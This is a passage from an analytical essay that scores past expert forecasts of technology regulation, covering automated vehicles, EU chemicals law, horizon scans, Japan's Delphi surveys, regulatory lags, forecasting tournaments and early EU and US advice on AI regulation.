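The Commissions left open one of the hardest questions, how safe an automated car must be, because they argued that this was a political choice for ministers. Parliament answered it in the Act, which says the vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Ministers must still set out the detailed safety principles, and the government planned to bring the full system into operation only in the second half of 2027. The Act did not change product liability law. The Commissions had recommended a separate review of that law, which the Law Commission began in 2025.

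This is the closest match between a report and a statute in the automated driving case, but it is the weakest evidence of foresight because the government had asked for a plan and then carried it out. A 2018 act had already settled one part of the subject before the Commissions began their main work. It made insurers compensate the victims of self-driving cars and recover the money from whoever was at fault, which is close to one of the insurance options on Ayers's list.

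### United Nations rules

Most countries outside North America require approval of a vehicle type before sale, and many of them share technical rules through a United Nations forum in Geneva. In June 2020 the forum adopted Regulation 157, the first binding international rule for a Level 3 system. It covered automated lane keeping at up to 60 kilometres an hour, on roads that ban pedestrians and keep opposing traffic apart. The car must record when the system is active and stop safely if the driver ignores a request to take over. In 2022 the forum extended the rule to speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour and to automatic lane changes.

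The regulators expected automation to spread gradually through private cars, first in traffic jams and then on faster motorways. Only a few carmakers, such as Mercedes-Benz, sold systems under the rule. The larger change came from taxi fleets on city streets, which the rule did not cover. The European Union wrote its own approval rules for driverless vehicles in August 2022, at first for small numbers of each type. The UN forum then began work on automated driving in general. Fischer notes that American officials helped shape the global technical regulation on the subject in 2026, although the United States is not part of the system of shared approvals.

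### Crashes and what followed

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The employee at the wheel was looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never predicted her path correctly.

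Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the death. No federal rule followed. The death mostly strengthened the senators who were resisting the bill to open the roads further to automated vehicles. A well-known accident can block a permissive law or prompt a strict one, so anyone forecasting "regulation after a crash" would have had to specify which.

NHTSA issued the first compulsory federal measure on 29 June 2021, ordering companies to report crashes involving systems at Level 2 or above, the most serious within a day. Collisions involving Tesla's Autopilot were a large part of the background to the order. The 2016 policy had asked companies to share such data voluntarily. NHTSA made reporting compulsory under its existing power to investigate defects, so it needed neither a new statute nor a round of public comment. In 2025 the agency reduced the reporting burden as part of a package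 to speed up deployment (Future Transport-News, *Trump administration introduces new US automated vehicle framework*).

The order proved useful after a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because, the department said, Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging. In 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports, and General Motors stopped funding the service that December.

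Much of the newest pressure for regulation comes from incidents that are dangerous but seldom fatal. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. Some had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. Three weeks later, Fischer reported a bill from Representative Kevin Mullin that would require a 24-hour hotline and make vehicles obey, within two minutes, an order to avoid an area. Similar requirements that California passed in 2024 took effect that July. Waymo had also recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars had repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Claims Journal connects NHTSA's planned driving standards to these failures.

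### Did the trolley problem predict any law?

In the 1960s the philosopher Philippa Foot described a runaway tram that will kill five people unless its driver steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. Writers on self-driving cars revived the problem in the 2010s, asking whether a car should swerve into one pedestrian to save several, or sacrifice its passenger. The Moral Machine, an online game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected about 40 million answers to such questions, and *Nature* published the results in 2018.

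This debate did anticipate one binding rule. Germany's 2021 act prohibits a car from weighing lives by personal characteristics when a collision will unavoidably endanger one person or another. The European Union's 2022 approval rules contain a similar ban. The German wording closely follows the ethics commission, which had discussed the dilemmas at length and concluded that no programmer could settle the hardest ones in advance. Participants in the Moral Machine tended to prefer saving the young over the old, a preference the law forbids cars to apply.

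Elsewhere the debate had little effect on the law. The 2016 American policy listed ethical considerations among the 15 subjects for companies to address, but the 2017 guidance dropped that subject. Britain's Act contains no rule for choosing whom a car should hit.

The accidents were also nothing like the thought experiment, in which a car must choose between victims. In Tempe, the software in Uber's car failed to predict where a pedestrian was going. Cruise's system did not register that a woman was underneath the car. Regulators responded with reporting duties, permit suspensions and plans for driving tests. A forecast of future rules based on public interest in trolley dilemmas would have predicted one clause in Europe and missed nearly everything else.

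### Scoring the case

The table separates forecasts about the technology from forecasts about law, because experts could be wrong about one and right about the other.

| Who expected or proposed what | Technology | Legal issue | Instrument | Timing of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway studies, 1990s: liability and certification will be obstacles | Wrong; assumed equipped lanes | Right | Mostly wrong, except for insurance | No date |
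| Brin, 2012: public access within five years | About three years early for driverless rides in one area; much earlier than most places | None | None | None |
| RAND, 2014: liability will shift, and states may conflict | Overestimated vehicle radio links | Right | Right that no early federal law was needed; the rest were options | No date |
| Volpe researchers, 2016: standards will obstruct cars without controls | Right | Right | Right | No date; changes from 2022 |
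| Federal policy, 2016: NHTSA may need new powers | Right | Right | Wrong so far | No date |
| House of Representatives, 2017: a federal statute | Expected large fleets too soon | Right | Wrong so far | Wrong |
| German ethics commission, 2017 | Right | Right | Largely right, and the same ministry prepared the law | No date; four years |
| Law Commissions, 2022 | Too early to judge | Right, but assigned | Right; the government had asked for the design | No date; 28 months |
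| Trolley debate, 2010s | Mostly wrong about how cars fail | Marginal | One clause in Germany and the EU | No date |

The highway studies were wrong about the technology but right to raise liability, because someone has to pay for a crash whether magnets or cameras guide the car. The mistake did more harm to their choice of remedies, because who needs protection from lawsuits depends on who owns the equipment. Brin was also wrong about the technology, since he misjudged when the cars would be ready. California limited the effect of his error by letting an agency write the detailed rules when the cars were closer to ready.

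The 2016 policy made the opposite mistake. It was fairly accurate about the technology but overestimated Congress's willingness to act. If NHTSA finishes a performance standard by January 2029, it will have addressed part of the problem the policy described, about 12 years later and without the power to approve vehicles before sale.

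## Foresight exercises that were checked afterwards

Experts who forecast regulation rarely check years later whether they were right. Halffman and Bal did so for chemicals in *Regulatory Futures in Retrospect* (2009). In 1995, they gathered thirty experts to discuss four scenarios for how Europe might regulate dangerous substances. Fourteen years later, they compared the scenarios with the law the European Union had since adopted.

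### Four scenarios for chemicals

Half the participants were natural scientists, including toxicologists and regulatory agency staff. The other half were social scientists who studied regulators, and some of them openly challenged the regulators' assumptions. The organisers hoped people would debate principles more freely without a particular substance or anyone's money at stake.

They built the scenarios from two disagreements. The first was whether expertise is universal or local. Regulators wanted shared test methods, so that a company would not have to repeat its application with slightly different tests in each country. Others thought some judgements depend on local conditions and politics, such as whether to protect every species in a stream or only the interesting ones. The second was how strictly to separate scientists from policy makers. The regulatory scientists generally wanted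 a sharp boundary that kept politics and private interests out of their work. Many of the social scientists replied that industry always finds a way to influence that work, and that standard methods leave out any harm that has no agreed test yet.

| | Sharp boundary between science and policy | Flexible boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise shared across Europe | International Experts: a European agency assesses chemicals by common standards | European Risk Consultation: routine assessment at European level, with wider consultation when a chemical is controversial |
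| Expertise tied to each country | European Coordination of Assessment: countries keep control and gradually align their procedures | Europe as a Translator: European bodies mediate between countries that see the problem differently |

In December 2006 the EU adopted REACH, its regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. REACH created the European Chemicals Agency, which opened in Helsinki the next year. The agency's scientific committees give opinions on risk, and the European Commission makes the main decisions on restrictions. Halffman and Bal concluded that the International Experts scenario had largely come true.

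The match is good but incomplete. National authorities still evaluate individual substances under REACH and nominate members of the agency's scientific committees, so part of the coordination scenario survived. REACH's best-known change, requiring companies to supply safety data before they may sell a chemical, has little to do with either disagreement. The scenario correctly described the instrument, a European agency, 11 years before the law, but it gave no date, so its timing can't be scored.

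There are stronger reasons for caution. Halffman and Bal assessed their own work. They recall that continued national control had seemed at least as likely in 1995, but they gave no probabilities at the time, so nobody can check this. A person picking one of the four scenarios at random would have had a 25% chance of being right, and the organisers did not pick one. Their scenarios covered every combination of the two disagreements, so one was bound to fit better than the rest.

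The problems they expected may be more informative than the match with later regulation. They had expected a system of this kind to struggle with disputes over which harms to test for, and in 1995 the leading example was endocrine disruption, in which a chemical interferes with hormones. The EU added endocrine disruptors to its general hazard classification system only in 2023. In 2009 Halffman and Bal also warned that chemicals law was becoming so complex that it might provoke a backlash. The Commission proposed simplifying several chemicals laws in July 2025, which fits the warning, though they had not said when a backlash would come or how likely it was.

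### Horizon scans in conservation

Other checks of foresight have mostly measured something other than law. Petersen (2008), in *Dealing with Uncertain Technological Risks*, reports that some participants at a 2008 workshop in Edinburgh called for a comparative study of past technology assessments, while others thought a fair amount of research already existed.

Conservation scientists have kept one of the better records. They have run an annual horizon scan since 2009. The idea came from conservationists' failure to foresee American and European support for biofuels, according to the Applied Ecologists Blog's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019). In a recent round, 32 participants consulted more than 600 people and submitted 96 issues. They scored the issues privately, discussed the best 36 at a workshop, scored those again and published the top 15.

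*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) used scientific papers and news coverage to assess how far the 15 topics from the first scan had developed. Five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged. The scan's precision was 73% (11 of 15) if moderate effects count as a success, and 33% (5 of 15) if only widespread effects do. Recall can't be calculated from this review, because it started from the scan's own topics and not from a list of everything that turned out to matter in conservation.

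The reviewers also asked whether 12 conservation organisations had taken up the topics. The share working on a topic had risen for nine of the 15 topics and fallen for the other six. Sutherland and colleagues found little sign that participants' expertise determined which topics the scans identified, which makes it less likely that participants were promoting their own fields.

None of this measured regulation, but two of the successful topics, microplastics and synthetic meat, did lead to laws. The United States banned plastic microbeads in rinse-off cosmetics in 2015, and the EU restricted microplastics in many products under REACH in 2023. Singapore approved a synthetic meat product for sale in 2020, while Italy banned such meat in 2023 and Florida did so in 2024. A horizon scan that named only the topic would count as a success in all three places, although a legislator could not have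 used it to predict which law to expect.

Later reviews have been less strict. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues reviewed about half the topics from the 2015 scan, choosing mainly those that had grown in importance. They wrote that the adoption of electric cars had "far exceeded projections". They compared the 2015 projection that 2% of the world's passenger cars might be electric by 2020 with electric cars' share of new sales that year, about 5%. But the projection was for cars in use, of which only about 1% were electric at the end of 2020, so it was too high.

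One of the 2015 topics was that governments were considering or adopting looser rules on recreational drugs. Sutherland and colleagues reported in the 2025 scan that this was advancing. The forecast was easy, since Uruguay and two American states had already legalised cannabis when it was made. Participants in the 2025 scan also wrote, incorrectly, that the EU's rules against products linked to deforestation came into force on 30 December 2024. Legislators postponed that date by a year in December 2024 and by another year in December 2025. The date in the statute was a poor forecast, as was the 2015 deadline for integrating drones.

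Before Covid-19, participants in a 2020 South African scan listed diseases that spread from animals to people, but they missed the main consequence. In *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, they admit that they had not considered what a pandemic would do to conservation. They describe their aim as preparedness, not perfect prediction.

### Japan's expert surveys

Japan has the longest record of checking its forecasts. Since 1971 its government has surveyed experts about every five years on what science and technology will achieve over the next 30 years. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which organisers ask each expert when a development will happen, show everyone a summary of the answers, and ask again. Some experts then move their answers towards the majority view, and the organisers report the median date. The first survey covered 644 topics, and the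 fifth, in 1992, covered 1,149.

The first check came with the fifth survey. Reviewers assessed 530 of the 1971 topics and found that 64% had come true at least in part, according to a summary by NISTEP, the government's science policy institute. The choice of topics raised that figure, because the reviewers took all the topics that experts had expected by 1991 but seem to have included those expected later only if they had already come true.

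Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reported on a larger review, in which expert panels judged the first five surveys. About 70% of the topics had come true at least in part. People often quote this figure, but most of it comes from topics that had only partly come true. The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), gave the results about 20 years after each survey:

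| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The institute's analysts attributed part of the decline to changes in the questions. From the third survey on, more topics concerned the widespread use of a technology, which depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so reviewers often chose "partly realised". The panels sometimes applied this category very generously. In 2009 they used it for a forecast that human efforts would help to balance the Earth's heat budget and for another about artificial intelligence that mimics thought in the brain.

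*Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2023) reviewed 1,596 topics, mainly from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again found that about 70% had been fully or partly realized. Staff searched press releases and news reports for evidence, sent the unclear cases to experts and settled the rest in meetings.

The larger review did not compare the forecast years with the actual ones, because it was often hard to say exactly when something had happened. Planners may care most about this timing, and Yokoo's examples suggest that the forecast dates were often inaccurate. Experts in the sixth survey expected livestock to be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015, but they answered just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Experts also kept pushing back their forecast for a way to stop cancers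 from spreading, which they expected by 1993 in the second survey, by 2007 or 2011 in the fifth, and by 2023 in the ninth. Yokoo considered it a weakness of the method that a median hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

Only a few topics depended directly on law or public consent. The fifth survey forecast that by 2006 Japan would have a standard for using genetically modified organisms outdoors and would be using them to clean up pollution. The panels marked this as unrealised for social reasons. But Japan had passed a law in 2003 that set approval rules for outdoor use, so the legal half of the forecast had arguably come true early. The survey's organisers had combined the standard and the clean-up in one topic, so the whole topic counted as unrealised. The panels also blamed social problems for two other misses, the disposal of high-level nuclear waste and organ transplants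 at rates close to those in Europe and the United States.

### "Late lessons" and false alarms

*Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), a collection of 14 case studies published by the European Environment Agency, deals more directly with regulation. The cases cover hazards that someone had warned about long before governments acted. For example, a British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos in 1898, and Britain completed its ban in 1999. The collection is evidence that governments can ignore good warnings for decades. But the editors chose cases in which the warning proved right, so the collection cannot show how often warnings are right.

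The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner then looked for examples themselves. Their 2007 paper, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, examined 88 cases that critics had called over-regulation. Hansen and Tickner described the study again in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume of the agency's *Late Lessons* (2013).

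The researchers counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. For each case, they looked first for findings from international scientific panels, then for findings from national bodies, and then for journal articles.

Only four of the 88 cases passed:

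- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, which itself caused some deaths;
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin;
- restrictions on treating food with radiation;
- measures against southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize.

About a third of the cases were real risks. For example, critics had called acid rain harmless to American forests, but it had damaged spruce and fir at high altitudes. In another third, the science was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that regulators had never acted on, such as the claim that a measles vaccine causes autism, or cases in which the critics had overlooked a different harm or a trade-off between risks.

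The study shows that the critics' lists were unreliable, but it is weaker evidence that unnecessary regulation is rare. Four of the 88 cases, about 5%, were false positives. However, the cases came mostly from a few books and articles and are not a sample of all precautionary rules. The result also depends on the third of cases that remain unsettled. Without them, there are about four false positives and 29 or so real risks, so roughly one in eight is a false positive. If regulators had acted in all the unsettled cases and every one proved harmless, false positives would make up over a third of the 88.

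Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false positives but argued that the researchers had used questionable criteria to label very uncertain risks as "real". The standard of proof also favoured a low count, because scientists are seldom highly confident that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" group.

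Hansen and colleagues counted regulations of dangers that were not real, whereas a false alarm in scoring technology assessments is a warning that was not followed by regulation. The alarms that regulators ignored are the closest equivalent among the 88 cases, but the researchers had no reason to ask whether anyone had predicted laws in response to them.

### How long regulation takes

Another way to forecast the timing of a law is to measure how long governments took to regulate earlier technologies. This regulatory lag differs from the delay a company faces when its product works but the law forbids its use, as with drone flights beyond the pilot's sight.

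There is little systematic data on lags outside industries that were already heavily regulated, such as insurance, so most estimates come from individual histories. They vary widely with the choice of dates:

| Technology | A long estimate | A short estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, United States | 22 years, from the Wright brothers' first flight (1903) to the Air Commerce Act (1926) | 12 years, from the first scheduled passenger service (1914) to the same Act |
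| Telephone and computer hacking, United States | About 25 years, from devices for making free calls (mid-1960s) to the first large federal crackdown (1990) | One year, from widely publicised break-ins by teenagers (1983) to the first federal computer crime law (1984) |
| High-frequency share trading | About 20 years, from the American rules that opened the way for electronic exchanges (1998) to the start of new EU rules (2018) | Five weeks, from the "flash crash" of May 2010 to American rules on halting trade in single shares |
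| Small drones, United States | 15 years, from the first strikes by armed military drones (2001) to Part 107 (2016) | Three years, from DJI's cheap camera drone (2013) to Part 107 |

The short estimates mostly start from a public shock or a popular product, and the long ones from the first working device. The long estimates measure how long a danger can exist before the law deals with it, while the short ones measure how fast officials can move once they are worried. The end date also matters, because an early rule may do very little. The American trading halts of 2010 at first covered only shares in the largest companies, and prosecutors could charge people with defrauding telephone companies long before there was any law on hacking.

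One objection is that old cases are a poor guide because politics and technology now move faster. The drone row gives some support to this, but only if the lag is measured from 2013. A more serious objection is that a lag may not measure the response to danger at all. Leaders of the American aviation industry asked for federal regulation in the 1920s because they thought the public would not trust aircraft without it. Established firms sometimes want rules that keep out competitors, and governments often want to extend their control over a new activity. Lags in such cases are weak evidence of how a government would react to a threat that no industry wanted it to regulate.

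A list of completed lags also leaves out technologies that are still waiting for a law, so it understates the average lag. The United States has never passed the recombinant DNA statute that people expected in 1977, so a table like the one above can't include it. Nevada's law on self-driving cars came before the product, so its lag would be negative.

### Forecasting tournaments

A forecasting tournament avoids many of the faults of the chemicals scenarios. The organisers write questions that will have a clear answer by a fixed date, the forecasters give probabilities, and someone else keeps score. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a bill an 80% chance of passing scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it passes and 0.8² =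 0.64 if it fails.

A low Brier score can be misleading when the forecasts are about legislation. Only 2 or 3% of the bills introduced in Congress become law, so a person who answers "3%" every time will average about 0.03 without knowing anything about politics. A fair test has to compare forecasters with that simple rule or use only bills with a real chance of passing.

Before the US Supreme Court heard the cases of its 2002–03 term, the legal scholar Theodore Ruger and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the decisions and asked 83 legal experts to do the same. The model used only six facts about each case, such as which lower court it came from. It predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, against 59% for the experts, although the two did about equally well on the votes of individual justices. The predictions were made months ahead, for cases the court had already agreed to decide.

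Most forecasting tournaments have similarly short horizons. In the largest, run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, nearly all the questions closed within about a year, and the best amateurs forecast very well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose team won, had earlier collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 political experts. He later wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead. Part 107 and the Supreme Court's ruling on cellular location records both came more than five years after the expert advice.

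Longer forecasts can sometimes succeed. Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead and found that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. Both change slowly, whereas a single election or court ruling can revive a bill or end its chances.

AI systems have recently caught up with good human forecasters on short-term questions. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on Metaculus questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas in spring 2025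 they had led by 20 points.

Forecasts over a few months could help a regulator judge whether a pending bill will pass. But the scores average over questions on many subjects, so they can't be used to tell whether people or machines are better at predicting legislation. A contest to predict the rules in force in 2036 could not be scored for ten years.

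## Expert forecasts of AI regulation so far

Governments have been asking experts how to regulate artificial intelligence since about 2016. The European Union passed one general statute, while the United States has used executive orders, state laws, existing federal powers and voluntary commitments. By December 2026, it was possible to compare some of the advice with the regulation that followed, although most of the EU statute's main duties had not yet taken effect.

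### The High-Level Expert Group

In June 2018 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members. In April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. That June it published 33 policy recommendations. Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019) summarises the main ones. ALLAI, an organisation whose founders worked on the recommendations, highlights 15 of them in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*.

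The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, set detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, required some other systems to disclose that they were AI, and added no requirements for the rest. The Act became law in 2024.

| Group's recommendation, 2019 | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Act as adopted, 2024 |
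|---|---|---|
| Regulate according to risk | Adopted | Kept |
| Ban mass scoring of individuals | Banned for public authorities | Extended to companies |
| Avoid unjustified biometric tracking | Limited live face recognition by the police, with exceptions | Kept, with further bans such as scraping faces from the internet |
| Make AI systems disclose that they are not human | Adopted | Kept |
| Consider compulsory assessment of systems with a significant impact on people | Adopted for high-risk systems, mostly as self-assessment | Kept, with an added assessment of fundamental rights |
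| Give AI no legal personality | None given | None given |

The expert group's Ethics Guidelines closely match the EU's AI Act, but the group shaped the law more than it predicted it. The European Commission appointed the group and then wrote the proposal for the Act. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* states that the high-risk requirements were "derived from the Ethics Guidelines". More than 350 organisations had tested the guidelines' checklist in 2019. According to the Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the test showed that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. All three became legal requirements for high-risk systems.

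These ideas also had sources outside the group. In *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, Burri traces similar principles through engineers' associations, companies, trade unions and campaign groups from 2015 onwards, and argues that the proposal incorporated norms that were already spreading. A forecaster in 2019 could have guessed most of the requirements for high-risk systems from the principles these bodies shared.

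ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #3b* compared the guidelines with the 2021 proposal and found no full equivalent for privacy, explainability, non-discrimination, or social and environmental well-being. The Commission could partly answer this criticism because other EU laws already covered privacy and discrimination. *Recital 27* of the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists all seven principles, but only as non-binding.

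In July 2020, the EU's high-level group on AI advised organisations to begin by assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights, according to Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020). The Commission left this assessment out of its proposal for the AI Act. The European Parliament put it back in 2023, despite the objection that it would duplicate other duties, which AWO (2023) recorded in a legal opinion. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) explains that the adopted Act makes the assessment mandatory. The requirement applies mainly to public bodies and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

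### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models because it classified systems by their intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, since it can write a poem, a contract or a computer program. None of the 15 recommendations on ALLAI's list concerns such models either.

The first calls for the AI Act to cover general-purpose AI systems came in August 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Later that year, Slovenia added an article on these systems while chairing the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate. The article mostly exempted them, since a general-purpose system would fall under the Act only once somebody gave it a regulated purpose. The Council reversed this in December 2022 with a new Article 4b, which extended high-risk requirements to general-purpose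 systems that might serve high-risk uses and left the details to the Commission.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the Council agreed its text. In June 2023 Parliament responded with Article 28b, which placed duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other products are built. A 2023 Council note compares this approach with the Council's. France, Germany and Italy then pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Agence Europe reported in December 2023 that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

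Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect them against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

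This was a large but understandable omission by the expert group. In 2019 the term "foundation model" did not exist, and the best language models could barely write a coherent page of a story. The Commission had less excuse, because OpenAI had described GPT-3 almost a year before the proposal. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, had also complained that the group neglected the power and infrastructure behind modern computing. This complaint pointed towards the problem legislators faced in 2023, when a few companies were supplying the models that others were adapting, though it did not forecast ChatGPT itself.

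### The 2026 amendment

Official timetables for the Act were also too optimistic. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024), drawn up when only the last formalities remained, forecast that the first bans would apply in December 2024, but they applied in February 2025. The high-risk duties, most of which were due in August 2026, faced a longer delay. Technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and some governments had not named supervisory authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider simplification of digital law.

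The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review that month, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices, 2 August 2028. If the first date holds, companies will begin to comply almost eight and a half years after the expert group made its recommendations.

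The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude, and AI systems for making child sexual abuse material. The Commission's proposal had contained neither ban. Then, in January, a scandal broke out when users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexualised images of women and children in large numbers. By April, both bans were on the agenda for negotiations with Parliament (Council of the EU, 2026). The bans began to apply on 2 December 2026.

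Nudification technology already existed when the expert group published its recommendations in June 2019. An app called DeepNude caused an outcry that same week, and its maker withdrew it within days. The 2021 proposal required people to label deepfakes, which does little for someone whose fake nude is already circulating. Experts and officials knew about the harm but chose a weaker measure, and that changed only after a scandal.

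### A survey of 29 experts

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) report one of the few structured attempts to ask experts where European AI policy was going. They ran a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi survey designed to bring out disagreement rather than consensus. They invited 203 people in April 2024, after Parliament had approved the AI Act, and 29 took part. Of these, 22 answered the first round, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and one the second.

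In the first round, participants rated how likely and how desirable various developments were. In the second, they answered questions about particular policies. The organisers did not give participants the full first-round results or ask them to revise their answers, so the survey cannot show whether discussion would have changed anyone's mind.

| Statement in the first round | Likely | Unlikely | Position in December 2026 |
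|---|---|---|---|
| AI will move too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation | 81% | 0% | Fits so far, but the period runs to 2034 |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger models in the next few years | About 10% | 46% | The doubters are mostly right so far |
| Strong global institutions for AI will exist by the end of the decade | 28% | 37% | Too early |
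| The Act's risk-based approach will prove future-proof | 34% | 24% | Too early |
| EU rules will drive companies and skilled workers away | 19% | 46% | No agreed way to measure it |

The remaining participants chose the middle of the scale. Each participant accounts for about five percentage points, so small differences mean little. Some statements were also too vague to judge right or wrong, because nobody defined "severe" restrictions or "strong" institutions in advance. Ojanen and colleagues say later events supported their finding on the lack of restrictions on large models, which is fair for Europe.

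Participants disagreed about whether other countries would copy the EU's rules and whether international cooperation should focus on the most advanced models. Some worried mainly about present harms such as discrimination and the power of large companies, while others worried mainly about disasters that future systems might cause. Most favoured regulating computing power and chips directly, but about a fifth opposed it.

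The surveyed experts agreed most strongly about enforcement. When they were asked what would keep the EU AI Act useful as technology changed, 84% rated sufficient resources for the authorities as somewhat or very important, and two thirds chose the highest rating. The Commission's power to update details of the Act came second. The features that EU officials usually emphasise scored lower, including a technology-neutral definition of AI and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under supervision.

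A rating of importance is not strictly a forecast, because no event could prove it wrong. But it implies that the Act's problems would come more from its implementation than from its wording, and this was borne out within two years. The high-risk duties were delayed largely because standards and authorities were not ready. Negotiators in April 2026 were still disputing, among other things, how to divide supervision between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. But the Act's scope mattered too, since the nudification ban filled a gap in its list of prohibitions. The change also came through a full legislative amendment, not the quicker updating powers that participants had ranked second.

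The participants' preferences were a poor guide to policy. Four fifths opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, including codes of practice, yet in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code as the main guide for developers of general-purpose models. Participants also saw value in a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The organisers had noticed that participants often thought the policies they most wanted, such as a larger role for citizens, were among the least likely to be adopted. Answers about likelihood are therefore more useful for anticipating law than answers about desirability.

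### American advice before 2023

In October 2016 a committee of federal officials published the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. People who sent in comments generally thought broad regulation of AI would be unwise and that agencies should adapt their existing rules. The committee took much the same approach, and also asked companies to keep the government informed of progress towards major milestones. It agreed with private experts that general AI, with abilities as broad as a person's, was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term worries about it should have little effect on current policy.

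A month earlier, a panel convened by Stanford University had reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. The panel thought regulating AI in general would be misguided, because the term has no clear definition and the risks differ so much between fields. This describes the next ten years of US federal policy quite well. However, the panel did not anticipate that the EU would pass a general law, after negotiators spent much of their time arguing about how to define AI.

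The advice to leave long-term concerns aside matched later policy least well. By July 2023 seven leading companies had promised the White House they would let outsiders test their most powerful models. That month *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al.) proposed safety standards for such models, compulsory registration and reporting, and possibly licences. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence.

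Anderljung and colleagues were therefore right about reporting, but less than four months ahead. This is weak evidence of foresight because the interval was so short and many of the co-authors came from leading AI companies. The 2016 report deserves some credit for raising the same subject seven years earlier, although it predicted that companies would volunteer the information.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this the previous July, so forecasting the revocation required only predicting who would win the election. Forecasting whether a policy will last is different from forecasting whether it will be adopted, and executive orders are among the easiest policies to undo.

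### California's report and SB 53

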